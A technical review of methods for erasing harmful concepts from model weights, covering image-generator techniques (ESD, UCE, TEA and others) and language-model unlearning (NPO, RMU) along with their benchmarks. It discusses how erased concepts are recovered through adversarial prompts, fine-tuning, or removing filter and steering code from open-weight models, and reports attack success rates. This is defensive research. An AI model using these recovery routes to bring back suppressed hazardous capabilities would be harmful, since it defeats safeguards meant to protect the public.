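# Erasing harmful concepts from model weights: removal or concealment, leakage between languages, and the cost of erasing several risks at once

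## What does it mean to erase a concept from a model's weights?

Concept erasure is an attempt to change a trained AI model so that it no longer produces one chosen thing, called the target concept, while keeping its other abilities intact. The target may be nudity or gore in an image generator, or knowledge useful for cyberattacks in a language model. Language-model researchers mostly call this unlearning. It is needed because developers train these models on text and pictures gathered from across the web. *VisualErase* (2026), a paper on image generators, points out that collections that large remain difficult to filter exhaustively. The trained models can therefore reproduce explicit content, recognisable people and copyrighted styles.

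### Weights, image generators and language models

Both kinds of model are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units called neurons. Each layer passes numbers to the next, and the strength of each connection between neurons is called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The model learns features through this process, without anyone writing them in by hand. In an image model, the first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. A large model has billions of weights, and no single weight represents nudity or a software flaw. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) therefore warn against thinking of a model as a database, where an operator can find an entry and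 delete it.

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture out of random noise, a little at a time. It learns to do this from spoiled pictures. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, set out the standard recipe: compress a training picture into a smaller array of numbers (a latent), add random noise n to it, and have a network, the noise predictor, estimate what noise went in. The predictor receives the noisy latent zₜ, the step number t and the caption c, and training minimises the average squared error

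‖n − Φ(zₜ, t, c)‖²

where Φ is the predictor. To generate a new picture, the model starts from almost pure noise, estimates the noise, subtracts some of it, and repeats, typically for around 50 steps. A decoder then turns the cleaned latent into a visible image.

A separate network called the text encoder turns the user's prompt into vectors, lists of numbers that carry its meaning. In Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of models used in many erasure studies, this encoder comes from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. The vectors influence the picture through cross-attention layers inside the noise predictor. In these layers, each word supplies a key, which determines how strongly a region of the unfinished picture responds to that word, and a value, which is the information the region receives. The layers use fixed weights to compute the keys and values.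 Editing those weights can change how the word "nude" affects a picture without changing the parts of the network that draw skin. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes some erasure methods that do this.

One more mechanism matters for what follows. Left to itself, a diffusion model follows prompts rather loosely, so at each step the software runs the predictor twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt (written ∅), and exaggerates the difference:

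guided estimate = Φ(zₜ, t, ∅) + s · [Φ(zₜ, t, c) − Φ(zₜ, t, ∅)]

This is classifier-free guidance, and the number s is the guidance scale. When s is above 1, the picture moves further towards the prompt than it would with the plain estimate. If an edit reduces the bracketed difference to zero for a word, that word no longer affects the picture, though the network may still be able to draw what the word describes.

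A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention mechanism adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a bank of neurons then transforms the result. The numbers that pass through the layers are called activations, and they exist only while the model is processing a text, whereas the weights stay the same for every text. The model uses the output of the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Any information the model gives a user about a virus comes either from its weights or from the text it is processing.

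### Why not simply use a filter?

Developers have easier ways to stop a harmful output than erasing a concept. A prompt filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter withholds finished text or pictures that break a rule. Neither changes the weights. Training a language model to refuse does change them, but the model learns a habit of declining. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) state in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that refusal alone does not establish that a concept has been removed.

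Filters make sense for a company that runs its model on its own servers, because customers cannot reach them. When a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the filter is a separate piece of software on the user's own computer. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call it trivial to disable. The developer also cannot take back a bad release. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found it sycophantic and encouraging of self-harm, but cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. They also report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

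*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open models only several months behind closed ones. Erasing a concept from the weights appeals to developers who release open models because the erasure is present in every copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy, lists unlearning among the safeguards these developers should invest in, but calls it early-stage. People who have the weights can also alter them. Casper and colleagues find that fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a modest set of examples, has consistently undone the best current unlearning methods. Whether an erasure survives fine-tuning depends on how it changed the weights.

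### Removal and suppression

Suppose a library wants to stop lending a certain book. The staff can destroy it or remove its card from the catalogue. Either way, a visitor who looks up the title finds nothing. But if the staff only remove the card, the book is still on the shelf, and anyone who knows roughly where to look can read it.

Removal, in this sense, means that the weights no longer hold the information needed to produce the target concept. Suppression means that the information is still there but the usual requests no longer bring it out. (Bogen and colleagues use "removal" more narrowly, for taking data out before training, and class nearly everything that developers do to a finished generative model as suppression.) Simply asking a model for the concept does not show which has happened. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) gives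 the example of a user who asks an erased model for a dog and gets a clear picture of something else. This could mean that the information about dogs is gone, since a diffusion model also returns a clear picture when given a meaningless string of letters. But a model that still holds that information and steers its output away from dogs would return much the same.

### The ideal, and what stands in for it

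A natural standard for complete removal is a model that never saw the concept during training. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) turns this standard into a definition. The reference model is trained from scratch on the whole training collection minus every example of the concept. An erasure method instead starts from the finished model and a forget set, a sample of examples that represent the concept. It often also uses a retain set, examples on which behaviour should stay the same. The method succeeds if the model it produces is indistinguishable from the reference model.

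Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different weights, and the comparison has to be between ranges of possible outcomes. A common way to make it precise uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set R of possible weights,

Pr[reference in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[erased in R] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. When both numbers are zero, the match is exact. This asks for far more than agreement on a list of test prompts.

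Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish concept erasure from an older goal, deleting particular records, such as one person's data after a privacy request. In their example, someone deletes two circles and a star from a training set of shapes. A model retrained without those three items still recognises circles, because plenty of circles remain. That is a good result for a privacy request, but a failure for a developer who wants the model to lose the concept of a circle. Concept erasure therefore has to generalise from the examples in the forget set to other examples of the same concept.

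The reference model rarely exists for a large system. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model takes in most of its data, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer would have to repeat it for each concept. Someone would also need to find every example of the concept, but researchers usually start from a model whose training data they neither control nor know in detail. It is also unclear where a concept ends. Bogen and colleagues ask whether removing Spiderman should extend to photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, which argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning", ask whether a model should lose only the step-by-step instructions for making a bomb or also the chemistry around them.

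The reference model would still have some ability in the target area. Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it without in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse. He appeared only in personal photographs in the training data, but the model can still generate him on request. Similarly, a language model that never read a paper on dangerous viruses would answer some questions about them correctly from general biology. Complete removal should therefore still leave a score above zero on the target, and a score of zero may mean the model has learned to avoid the subject.

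Most studies test the erased model's behaviour instead of comparing it with a retrained model. They count how often it produces the target when asked, then compare its responses to harmless requests with the original model's. The closeness of those responses is called benign fidelity. Yoon and colleagues object that counting failed answers rewards a model for refusing everything, even though the retrained model would have answered some of the questions. I think this objection would be hard to meet with plain requests alone, which is why more thorough studies also try to recover the target with unusual inputs or a relearning test. A relearning test briefly trains the model further to measure how quickly, and from how little data, the ability returns.

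### Measures and test sets

Several measures recur in the literature. The target detection rate is the share of generated pictures in which an automatic classifier finds the target concept. Lu and colleagues, for instance, used a general classifier for objects such as dogs and a separate one for painting styles. The equivalent for language models is multiple-choice accuracy, the share of questions on the target subject that the model answers correctly. With four options per question, guessing scores 25 per cent on average, so an erased model that scores close to that performs like one with no knowledge of the subject. Attack success rate measures how often deliberate attempts to bring back the erased concept succeed. It depends heavily on how hard the attackers tried, so a low rate against weak attacks is weak evidence that the concept is gone.

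Two further measures of image quality are FID and the CLIP score. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the overall statistics of two collections of pictures, usually generated ones and real photographs, as an image-recognition network represents them. A lower FID is better. The CLIP score uses the CLIP model mentioned above to measure how well a picture matches a piece of text. Researchers want it to be high for harmless prompts and low when they compare the erased model's pictures with the name of the target. CLIP scores fall in a narrow range, so a gap of a few points can matter a lot. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, pictures of unrelated concepts scored around 30, and pictures from a plain request for the erased concept scored between about 20 and 24.

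Researchers also share test sets, so their results are easier to compare. I2P (inappropriate image prompts) contains several thousand human-written prompts for image generators that tend to produce sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing pictures, often without using explicit words. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. It has no reference model retrained without the hazardous material, so Yoon and colleagues treat it as a measure of suppressed capability.

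TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, provides the missing reference by using invented facts. Its designers made up 200 authors, so that no model could have read about them. Researchers teach a model facts about all of them, erase some, and compare the result with a model retrained without the erased facts. They measure how much probability each model gives to the right answer relative to wrong ones. Yoon and colleagues complain that several later papers use TOFU but leave out the retrained model, even though the authors were invented to make that comparison possible. Even when used properly, TOFU tests a few facts that a model learned recently and in isolation, which may well be easier to remove than knowledge of chemistry that it picked up from thousands of documents.

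Erasing a concept raises three doubts. The first is whether the ability is gone or only hidden. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of work on language models, still lists guarantees of forgetting as an open problem. The second is whether erasure extends across languages, which the survey also lists as open. A developer may erase a concept in English and find that the model answers the same question in another language. The third is how much erasure damages the rest of the model. Lu and colleagues found that the image methods that best withstood attempts to recover erased concepts also tended to do the most damage to unrelated ones, and a developer who wants to remove nudity, gore and several other risks from one model has to accept some damage for each.

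## How are concepts erased from image generators?

A prompt affects the image through the text encoder and then the noise predictor's cross-attention layers, and researchers have tried to erase concepts at both points. Early methods retrained the noise predictor or rewrote its cross-attention weights. Several of the newest methods change the text encoder instead.

### Fine-tuning by negative guidance

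Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), a fine-tuning method that needs only the name of the target concept. It requires no collected pictures, because the model generates its own training material. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original noise predictor, Φ*, and trains a second copy, Φ. As *FlowErase-RL* (2026) sets out the method, training minimises the average squared difference between Φ(zₜ, t, c), the edited model's noise estimate for the concept's name c, and this target:

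Φ*(zₜ, t, ∅) − η · [Φ*(zₜ, t, c) − Φ*(zₜ, t, ∅)]

This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with the guidance scale s replaced by −η. The first term is the original model's estimate for an empty prompt, and the bracket is the change that the concept's name makes to that estimate. The minus sign reverses the change, and η scales it. If η were 0, the concept's name would have the same effect as an empty prompt. At η = 1, the edited model moves away from the concept by as much as the original moved towards it.

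The user's software still applies ordinary guidance. If the estimate for an empty prompt has stayed the same, the concept's pull on the finished picture becomes −s·η times the original difference, where s is the guidance scale. With s = 7 and η = 1, guidance pushes the picture by seven times that difference in the opposite direction. The network can reach the target by learning to steer away from the concept, so training doesn't require it to lose the information it holds about that concept.

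ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends on particular words in the prompt. This suits an artist's style, which users normally request by name. ESD-u trains all the other layers. The project page for *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* recommends it for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. However, *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) mainly uses ESD-x because ESD-u can significantly degrade other concepts.

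Other fine-tuning methods lead the model towards a harmless substitute, called an anchor, instead of away from the target. One of them teaches the model to treat "grumpy cat" as "cat". Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, write the general objective as a sum of two errors:

‖Φ(zₜ, t, target) − Φ*(zₜ, t, anchor)‖² + ‖Φ(zₜ, t, kept) − Φ*(zₜ, t, kept)‖²

The second error applies to concepts that should not change. Training has to sample half-finished pictures at many noise levels, and Pham and colleagues estimate that it usually takes thousands of fine-tuning steps.

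### Solving for new cross-attention weights

UCE, the method of *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), avoids those steps by working only on text vectors. It replaces the two matrices that give each word its key and its value in a cross-attention layer, using the same calculation for each. Let W_old be the old matrix, E the list of target vectors c, and P the list of vectors p to preserve. For each target, the developer chooses a desired output v*, usually the output that the old matrix gives for an anchor. The new matrix W minimises

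Σ_E ‖Wc − v*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wp − W_old p‖²

This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, so it has an exact formula. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero and collecting terms gives

W = (Σ_E v*cᵀ + Σ_P W_old ppᵀ) · (Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ppᵀ)⁻¹

where ccᵀ is the square matrix of all products of two entries of c.

A two-dimensional example shows what the formula does. In it, the old matrix is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The target is (1, 0), the anchor is (0, 1), and the one preserved vector is (0.6, 0.8). The formula gives a new matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). This matrix sends the target to (0, 1), where the anchor was, and leaves (0.6, 0.8) in place. But it also moves (0.8, 0.6), which is neither the target nor a preserved vector, to (0.45, 0.95).

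This happens because (0.8, 0.6) equals 0.35 times the target plus 0.75 times the preserved vector. The edit keeps the preserved part and maps the target part to the anchor. A harmless word whose vector overlaps with the target's will shift in the same way unless the developer lists it for preservation, which is one way erasure harms nearby concepts.

Listing more words helps only up to a point. If (0.8, 0.6) is added to the preserved list, no two-by-two matrix can satisfy all three constraints. The least-squares solution spreads the error, so the target lands at about (0.07, 0.93) and (0.6, 0.8) moves to about (0.76, 0.64). The CLIP vectors in early versions of Stable Diffusion have 768 entries, so the matrix can satisfy far more constraints, but the same kind of limit applies. If the lists are too short, the second bracket in the formula has no inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026) gives UCE's objective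 with a third term that guarantees an inverse. A penalty on the overall change, λ‖W − W_old‖², has this effect because it adds λ to each diagonal entry of the matrix before inversion.

### Combining many separate edits

UCE can erase several concepts at once by adding more terms to the sums. *MACE* (2024), short for mass concept erasure, combines this kind of formula with fine-tuning. For each concept i, it trains a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on that changes a weight matrix by adding ΔWᵢ, the product of two thin matrices. Each change works well alone, but merging them into one model is difficult.

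The simplest way is to average the add-ons. *Mosaic* (2026) merges the modules of another method, EraseAnything, in this way. With ten concepts, though, each add-on then contributes only a tenth of its original change. MACE instead looks for a single matrix W that imitates each add-on on its own concept:

Σᵢ Σ_{e in concept i} ‖We − (W₀ + ΔWᵢ)e‖² + Σ_P ‖Wp − W₀p‖²

Here W₀ is the original matrix, e runs over text vectors for concept i, and p runs over vectors for general concepts that should stay the same. As with UCE, a formula gives W directly. The add-on for one celebrity only has to affect how W acts on that celebrity's vectors, so it need not weaken the other add-ons. But if two concepts have overlapping vectors, their add-ons conflict and the fit is a compromise.

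According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE can erase up to 100 concepts at once but takes a lot of compute because each concept needs its own training run. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists a later method, EMCID, that can make over 1,000 changes at once. These counts don't measure how much of the model's harmless ability remains.

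### Widening the set of erased inputs

Users can ask for a concept without naming it. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, give the example of a model that still draws jeeps after "car" has been erased. UCE changes how the model handles listed text vectors, but the edit includes no information that a jeep is a car. Pham and colleagues make the same point about Barack Obama, whom a user can describe as the first Black US president.

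To address this, Pham and colleagues train on the target in many contexts, such as a named actor waving or wearing a red suit, and pair each prompt with an anchor in the same context. The model can then learn to remove the actor but keep the waving. With methods that edit cross-attention, full prompts caused severe over-forgetting, because the text encoder mixes the actor and the waving into the same vectors. For these methods, the researchers blend context only into the vectors of the words that name the target.

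Adversarial training automatically searches for inputs that restore an erased concept. Receler adds a small network, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer of the U-Net, the noise predictor in early versions of Stable Diffusion. The erasers amount to 0.37 per cent of the U-Net's weights and are trained on the same negative-guidance target as ESD. Training alternates between two steps. First, an algorithm looks for extra input vectors that restore the erased concept while the erasers stay fixed. Then the vectors are held fixed while the erasers learn to remove the concept even when the vectors are present. Because the vectors don't have to match real words, this training covers a wider range of inputs than any list of synonyms would.

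A wider erasure can easily affect harmless pictures. Huang and colleagues therefore use the attention maps to mark where the concept appears in the picture, and penalise the eraser for changing anything outside that area. Protection against unusual inputs still depends on the search, since an input unlike any the algorithm found may produce the erased concept.

### Editing the text encoder

AdvUnlearn, another adversarial training method, builds on ESD and can change either the U-Net or the text encoder. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* reports that AdvUnlearn's designers found it most robust when they changed the text encoder. Two methods from 2026, HiRM and TEA, change only the text encoder.

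In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) developed HiRM from an earlier finding that CLIP's first block of layers determines many visual attributes. In their tests with prompts likely to produce nudity, Diff-QuickFix, an existing method that edits that block directly, reduced the share of nude pictures from 24.81 to 7.09 per cent. When they pushed the block's outputs towards random vectors instead, the share fell to 0.75 per cent, but the CLIP score for ordinary captions fell from 0.310 to 0.187. The early layers hold general features that many concepts share, so scrambling them damages everything built from them.

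HiRM still changes only the first block's weights, but measures success at the last block, where the encoder has combined the features into a complete meaning. For a prompt of T tokens, it minimises

(1/T) · Σₜ ‖hₜ − k·rₜ‖²

where hₜ is the last block's output for token t, rₜ is a random direction, and k sets how strongly training pulls the output that way. A second version, HiRM-S, uses a meaningful destination instead, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. Nudity has no obvious substitute of this kind, so HiRM-S subtracts from the prompt's vectors an estimate of the nudity in them, calculated from pairs of prompts with and without it. On I2P, HiRM-S reduced nude pictures from 17.80 to 0.66 per cent, and the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 0.315 to 0.306.

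TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) aims to make a text encoder's vectors for harmful prompts indistinguishable from those for harmless ones. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 50 prompts containing nudity and five harmless anchors for each. One anchor kept the original prompt's garden setting but described a woman in a summer dress. A small network called a discriminator learns to tell whether a token's vector came from a nudity prompt or an anchor. The encoder, trained in alternation with the discriminator, learns to produce vectors that the discriminator can't classify correctly. A preservation term in the training loss keeps the anchors' vectors close to their original values.

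Farashah and colleagues justify this design with an inequality:

risk on target prompts ≤ risk on harmless prompts + ½ · d

Risk is the probability that the picture shows the target. The value d ranges from 0 to 2 and measures how well the best available classifier can separate the two kinds of prompt by their vectors. If d is zero, a prompt asking for nudity produces it no more often than a harmless prompt does. But the inequality applies to an assumed population of target prompts, and an attacker can write prompts unlike those in the training pairs.

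TEA aligns every token, including words that both prompts share. This matters because attention inside the encoder spreads information about nudity to the vectors of neighbouring words. When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the words naming the concept, average attack success rose from 1.14 to 11.76 per cent. The table gives their main results for Stable Diffusion v1.4, averaged over three sets of prompts designed to make the model generate nudity again.

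| Method | What it changes | Training time | Attack success | CLIP score, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Nothing | None | 92.58% | 31.45 |
| ESD | Noise predictor | About 0.7 hours | 32.62% | 30.55 |
| UCE | Cross-attention weights | About 2 seconds | 43.36% | 31.28 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | About 15 hours | 1.38% | 29.17 |
| TEA | Text encoder | About 5 seconds | 1.14% | 30.72 |

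The size of these gaps depends on the test settings. For ESD on Ring-A-Bell, one of the three sets, Farashah and colleagues measured 26.17 per cent, while Lee and colleagues measured 78.95 per cent on one version of the same attack. Lee and colleagues also set a lower threshold for counting a picture as nude, which may explain part of the difference. TEA leaves the noise predictor frozen, so that network keeps any ability it had to generate nudity.

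### Generators built on transformers

ESD, UCE and MACE were designed for U-Nets, but newer generators such as FLUX use transformers, the type of network behind language models. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the older methods do not transfer directly. They mainly change a U-Net's separate cross-attention layers, through which the text prompt influences the image. FLUX puts text and image tokens into one sequence, where they all attend to each other, so it has no separate cross-attention matrices to edit. Simple adaptations of the older methods remove only part of the concept.

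The text encoder also makes concepts harder to erase from FLUX, which relies heavily on T5. T5 learned to represent whole sentences, whereas CLIP works well for single words. When Fan and colleagues searched T5's vocabulary for the words closest to "nude", they got "lean", "deer" and "girl", so an erasure method that finds related words by comparing vectors would choose poor matches. T5's output for a prompt is also about 18 times larger than CLIP's, so searching for adversarial prompts takes a lot of computation.

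FLUX also predicts something different. It belongs to a family called rectified flow models, which learn a nearly straight path from noise to picture and predict a velocity, the direction and speed of travel along that path. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, another model of this family. That seems too strong, because EraseAnything++ uses ESD's target with velocities in place of noise estimates:

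v(xₜ, ∅, t) − η · [v(xₜ, c, t) − v(xₜ, ∅, t)]

Here v is the original model's velocity, xₜ is the unfinished picture, and η is 2. Fan and colleagues train a LoRA to match this target, with a penalty that reduces attention from image tokens to the concept's word. They first tried setting that attention to zero, but small misspellings brought the concept back. They also shuffle the word order during training so that the model doesn't just learn to ignore one position in the prompt.

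To protect other abilities, EraseAnything++ keeps the velocities for unrelated concepts close to the original. Because T5 is a poor judge of relatedness, Fan and colleagues have GPT-4o choose these concepts. They then control the conflict between erasing and preserving at every training step. Let g_e and g_p be the gradients of the erasure loss and the preservation loss, which show how to change the weights to reduce each one. If following g_e would raise the preservation loss faster than a tolerance ε allows, the method steps along g_e + λ·g_p instead, with

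λ = (−g_e · g_p − ε) / ‖g_p‖²

This is just enough of g_p to bring the damage back to the tolerated level. Computing both gradients would double the computation, so in practice the method adjusts λ based on whether the preservation loss has risen.

Fan and colleagues generated pictures from 4,703 I2P prompts and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet, an automatic detector. The count fell from 605 for the original FLUX to 182 for EraseAnything++ and 173 for an adapted UCE. Excluding armpits, bellies and feet, it was 228 for the original and 58 for each method. The methods differ clearly on harmless pictures, where UCE worsened the FID from 21.32 to 30.71 and EraseAnything++ only to 21.67. Fan and colleagues also claim the lowest attack success on every benchmark, but in their own Ring-A-Bell results, 22.93 per cent of attacks succeed against EraseAnything++ and only 11.01 per cent against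 ESD-x. On a set called ReFlux, 86.24 per cent of attacks against EraseAnything++ still succeed.

Text-encoder methods avoid much of this redesign, because an edited encoder can replace the original one. Lee and colleagues put a CLIP encoder edited with their method, HiRM, into FLUX without further training, and the success rate of one version of the Ring-A-Bell attack fell from 88.42 to 37.89 per cent. FLUX also reads the prompt through T5, which HiRM does not change, so T5 may well account for some of the attacks that still succeed. Combining HiRM with the original EraseAnything lowered the rate to 3.16 per cent, compared with 29.47 per cent for EraseAnything alone.

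TEA edits both kinds of encoder, CLIP and T5. Farashah and colleagues trained the encoders for Stable Diffusion 3.5, where average attack success fell from 42.79 to 7.49 per cent. They then loaded the same encoders unchanged into FLUX.1-dev, where the average fell from 66.24 to 24.51 per cent. Most of the remaining success came from Ring-A-Bell attacks, 48.10 per cent of which still succeeded as measured by NudeNet.

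Farashah and colleagues warn against reading that figure simply as failed erasure. They looked at pictures that NudeNet had flagged and found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. When they used LlavaGuard, which rates whether a whole picture is unsafe, the Ring-A-Bell rate was 16.46 per cent. But LlavaGuard is more lenient in general, and gave the unedited FLUX 46.84 per cent where NudeNet gave 72.15. By LlavaGuard's ratings, TEA removed about two thirds of the successful attacks on this set, and roughly one attack in six still worked.

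### Steering without changing the weights

Some methods intervene only while the model is generating a picture. Safe Latent Diffusion steers each step away from unsafe content, and SAFREE moves the prompt's vectors away from directions associated with such content. Neither needs training, but Farashah and colleagues found that both make generation take about 1.5 times as long. In their tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4, SAFREE still let 55.58 per cent of attacks through. Neither method changes the weights, so users of a published model can leave out the steering code as easily as a filter.

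## How is hazardous knowledge erased from language models?

The same layers of a language model handle a question about a dangerous virus and one about baking bread, so developers have no separate text encoder to edit in isolation. Erasure methods therefore differ mainly in where they intervene. Gradient ascent and its successors change the probabilities the model gives to hazardous text, while RMU changes the activations inside the model. PISCES and EMBER edit selected weights directly. Some newer methods filter each weight update so that it disturbs less of the model's harmless knowledge.

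### Lowering the probability of hazardous text

Training normally uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps so that the model gives each training text a higher probability. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set, minimising the average of log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to a text in that set. In theory, this should roughly undo what the model learned from those texts.

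In practice it soon wrecks the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, used it to try to erase some of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model with 7 billion weights. The model's score on other knowledge quickly fell to zero, and the model began to write gibberish.

The logarithm explains much of this. Halving p, the probability of the correct answer, lowers log p by the same amount whether p is one half or one in a billion, so the loss has no minimum where training could stop. In a simple classifier, the gradient for the correct answer is (1 − p)·x, where x is the input. Ordinary training pushes p towards 1, where this gradient vanishes, but ascent pushes p towards 0, where the gradient is close to x. The steps therefore don't shrink, even after the model has stopped giving the answer.

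Gradient difference adds a term for harmless text. It minimises log p − log q, where q is the probability of a text in the retain set. This helps, but doesn't prevent the collapse. When Zhang and colleagues erased 1 per cent of the authors, both methods came closest to the retrained model at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. A developer would have to stop training at the best step, which varied between tasks with no clear pattern.

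Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the loss itself. It adapts direct preference optimization, a common way to train chatbots on pairs of answers, which makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. NPO drops the better answer and treats the forget text as the worse one. It minimises the average of

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the original model's probability for the text and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient from plain ascent multiplied by a weight:

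w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start of training, p equals p₀, so w is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. Once training has reduced p to a hundredth of p₀, w is about 0.02 if β is 1, and the text has almost no further effect on the weights. If β is 0.1, w is still about 0.77. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues proved how much this slows the damage in logistic regression, a far simpler model than a language model, when the forget examples barely overlap. The distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO, so taking ten times as many steps adds a roughly fixed amount.

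On TOFU, a statistical test compared each erased model with one retrained without the erased authors, and a p-value above 0.05 counted as meaningful forgetting. When 5 per cent of the authors were erased, only versions of NPO passed. At 10 per cent, only NPO with a retain term passed while largely preserving the model's other abilities. With a heavier retain term, it also passed at 50 and 90 per cent. These are good results, but passing means only that the test found no clear difference between the two models.

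The retain term also made the forgetting more accurate, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO changes the facts in it. After unlearning, their model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, much as a retrained model would.

These losses don't measure where the information is stored in the network. NPO stops lowering the probability of the listed texts once they are improbable, even if the model could still produce the same facts in other words. The facts would count as removed only if other phrasings were also improbable and the model recovered them no faster in a relearning test than a model that had never learned them.

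### Redirecting the activations

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, ignores the output probabilities and trains on the activations at one chosen layer. It comes from the project behind the WMDP test, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built to measure hazardous knowledge. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives its loss as the sum of two terms. For a forget text of T tokens, the first is

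(1/T) · Σₜ ‖hₜ − c·u‖²

where hₜ is the edited model's activation for token t, u is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training, and c is a number that sets the size of the target. HiRM, the text-encoder method, has nearly the same forget term. The second term applies to retain text:

α · (1/T) · Σₜ ‖hₜ − h⁰ₜ‖²

Here h⁰ₜ is the original model's activation for the same token. The first term pushes the activations for all hazardous text toward the same arbitrary point, and the second, weighted by α, keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values.

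Training changes only a few layers. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the layers that RMU updates and the layer where it measures the loss as separate settings for the developer to tune. The number c also has to be chosen carefully. According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), it affects both the size of activations and how closely they line up with u, and the normal size of activations differs between layers. Adaptive RMU, a variant described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), sets the target's size in proportion to that of the original activation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that a random direction is a poor target because it treats all features alike, and replaces it with one that concentrates on the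 features most important to the forget text.

One version of *The WMDP Benchmark* describes and tests a closely related method, CUT (contrastive unlearn tuning). It has the same retain term, but shifts hazardous activations in a direction meant to represent ignorance. Li and colleagues calculate that direction by taking the activations for a prompt that calls the model a novice in, say, penetration testing and subtracting those for a prompt that calls it an expert.

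The researchers used biology papers and cybersecurity documents from GitHub as forget sets, and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but training on these tended to restore the erased knowledge. They didn't try to erase chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the damage to the model.

CUT reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent on WMDP's biology questions and from 42.9 to 24.9 per cent on its cybersecurity questions. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent. Average accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general and academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent, but it fell sharply in virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to the targeted knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT removed introductory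 knowledge in both.

NPO and RMU are still standard baselines. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method, UUE, scores lower than RMU on both parts of WMDP and slightly higher on MMLU.

### One question in two models

When the original model answers a four-option question about a laboratory technique for working with a dangerous virus, it first looks up an embedding for each token. Its early layers combine the pieces of the virus's name into an activation that represents that virus. Neurons in later layers add facts that the model learned about the virus. Attention carries the relevant facts to the end of the question, where the last layer gives the highest probability to the letter of the correct option.

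In the RMU-edited model, the embeddings and the lowest layers are unchanged, so processing starts as before. At the virus's name, the output of the edited layers jumps to somewhere near c·u. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* compares this to a step function, because once the model detects a hazardous concept, the activations for all the following tokens are distorted too. The later layers keep their original weights but now receive almost the same vector whatever the question was, so the probabilities they give to the four letters have little to do with the right answer.

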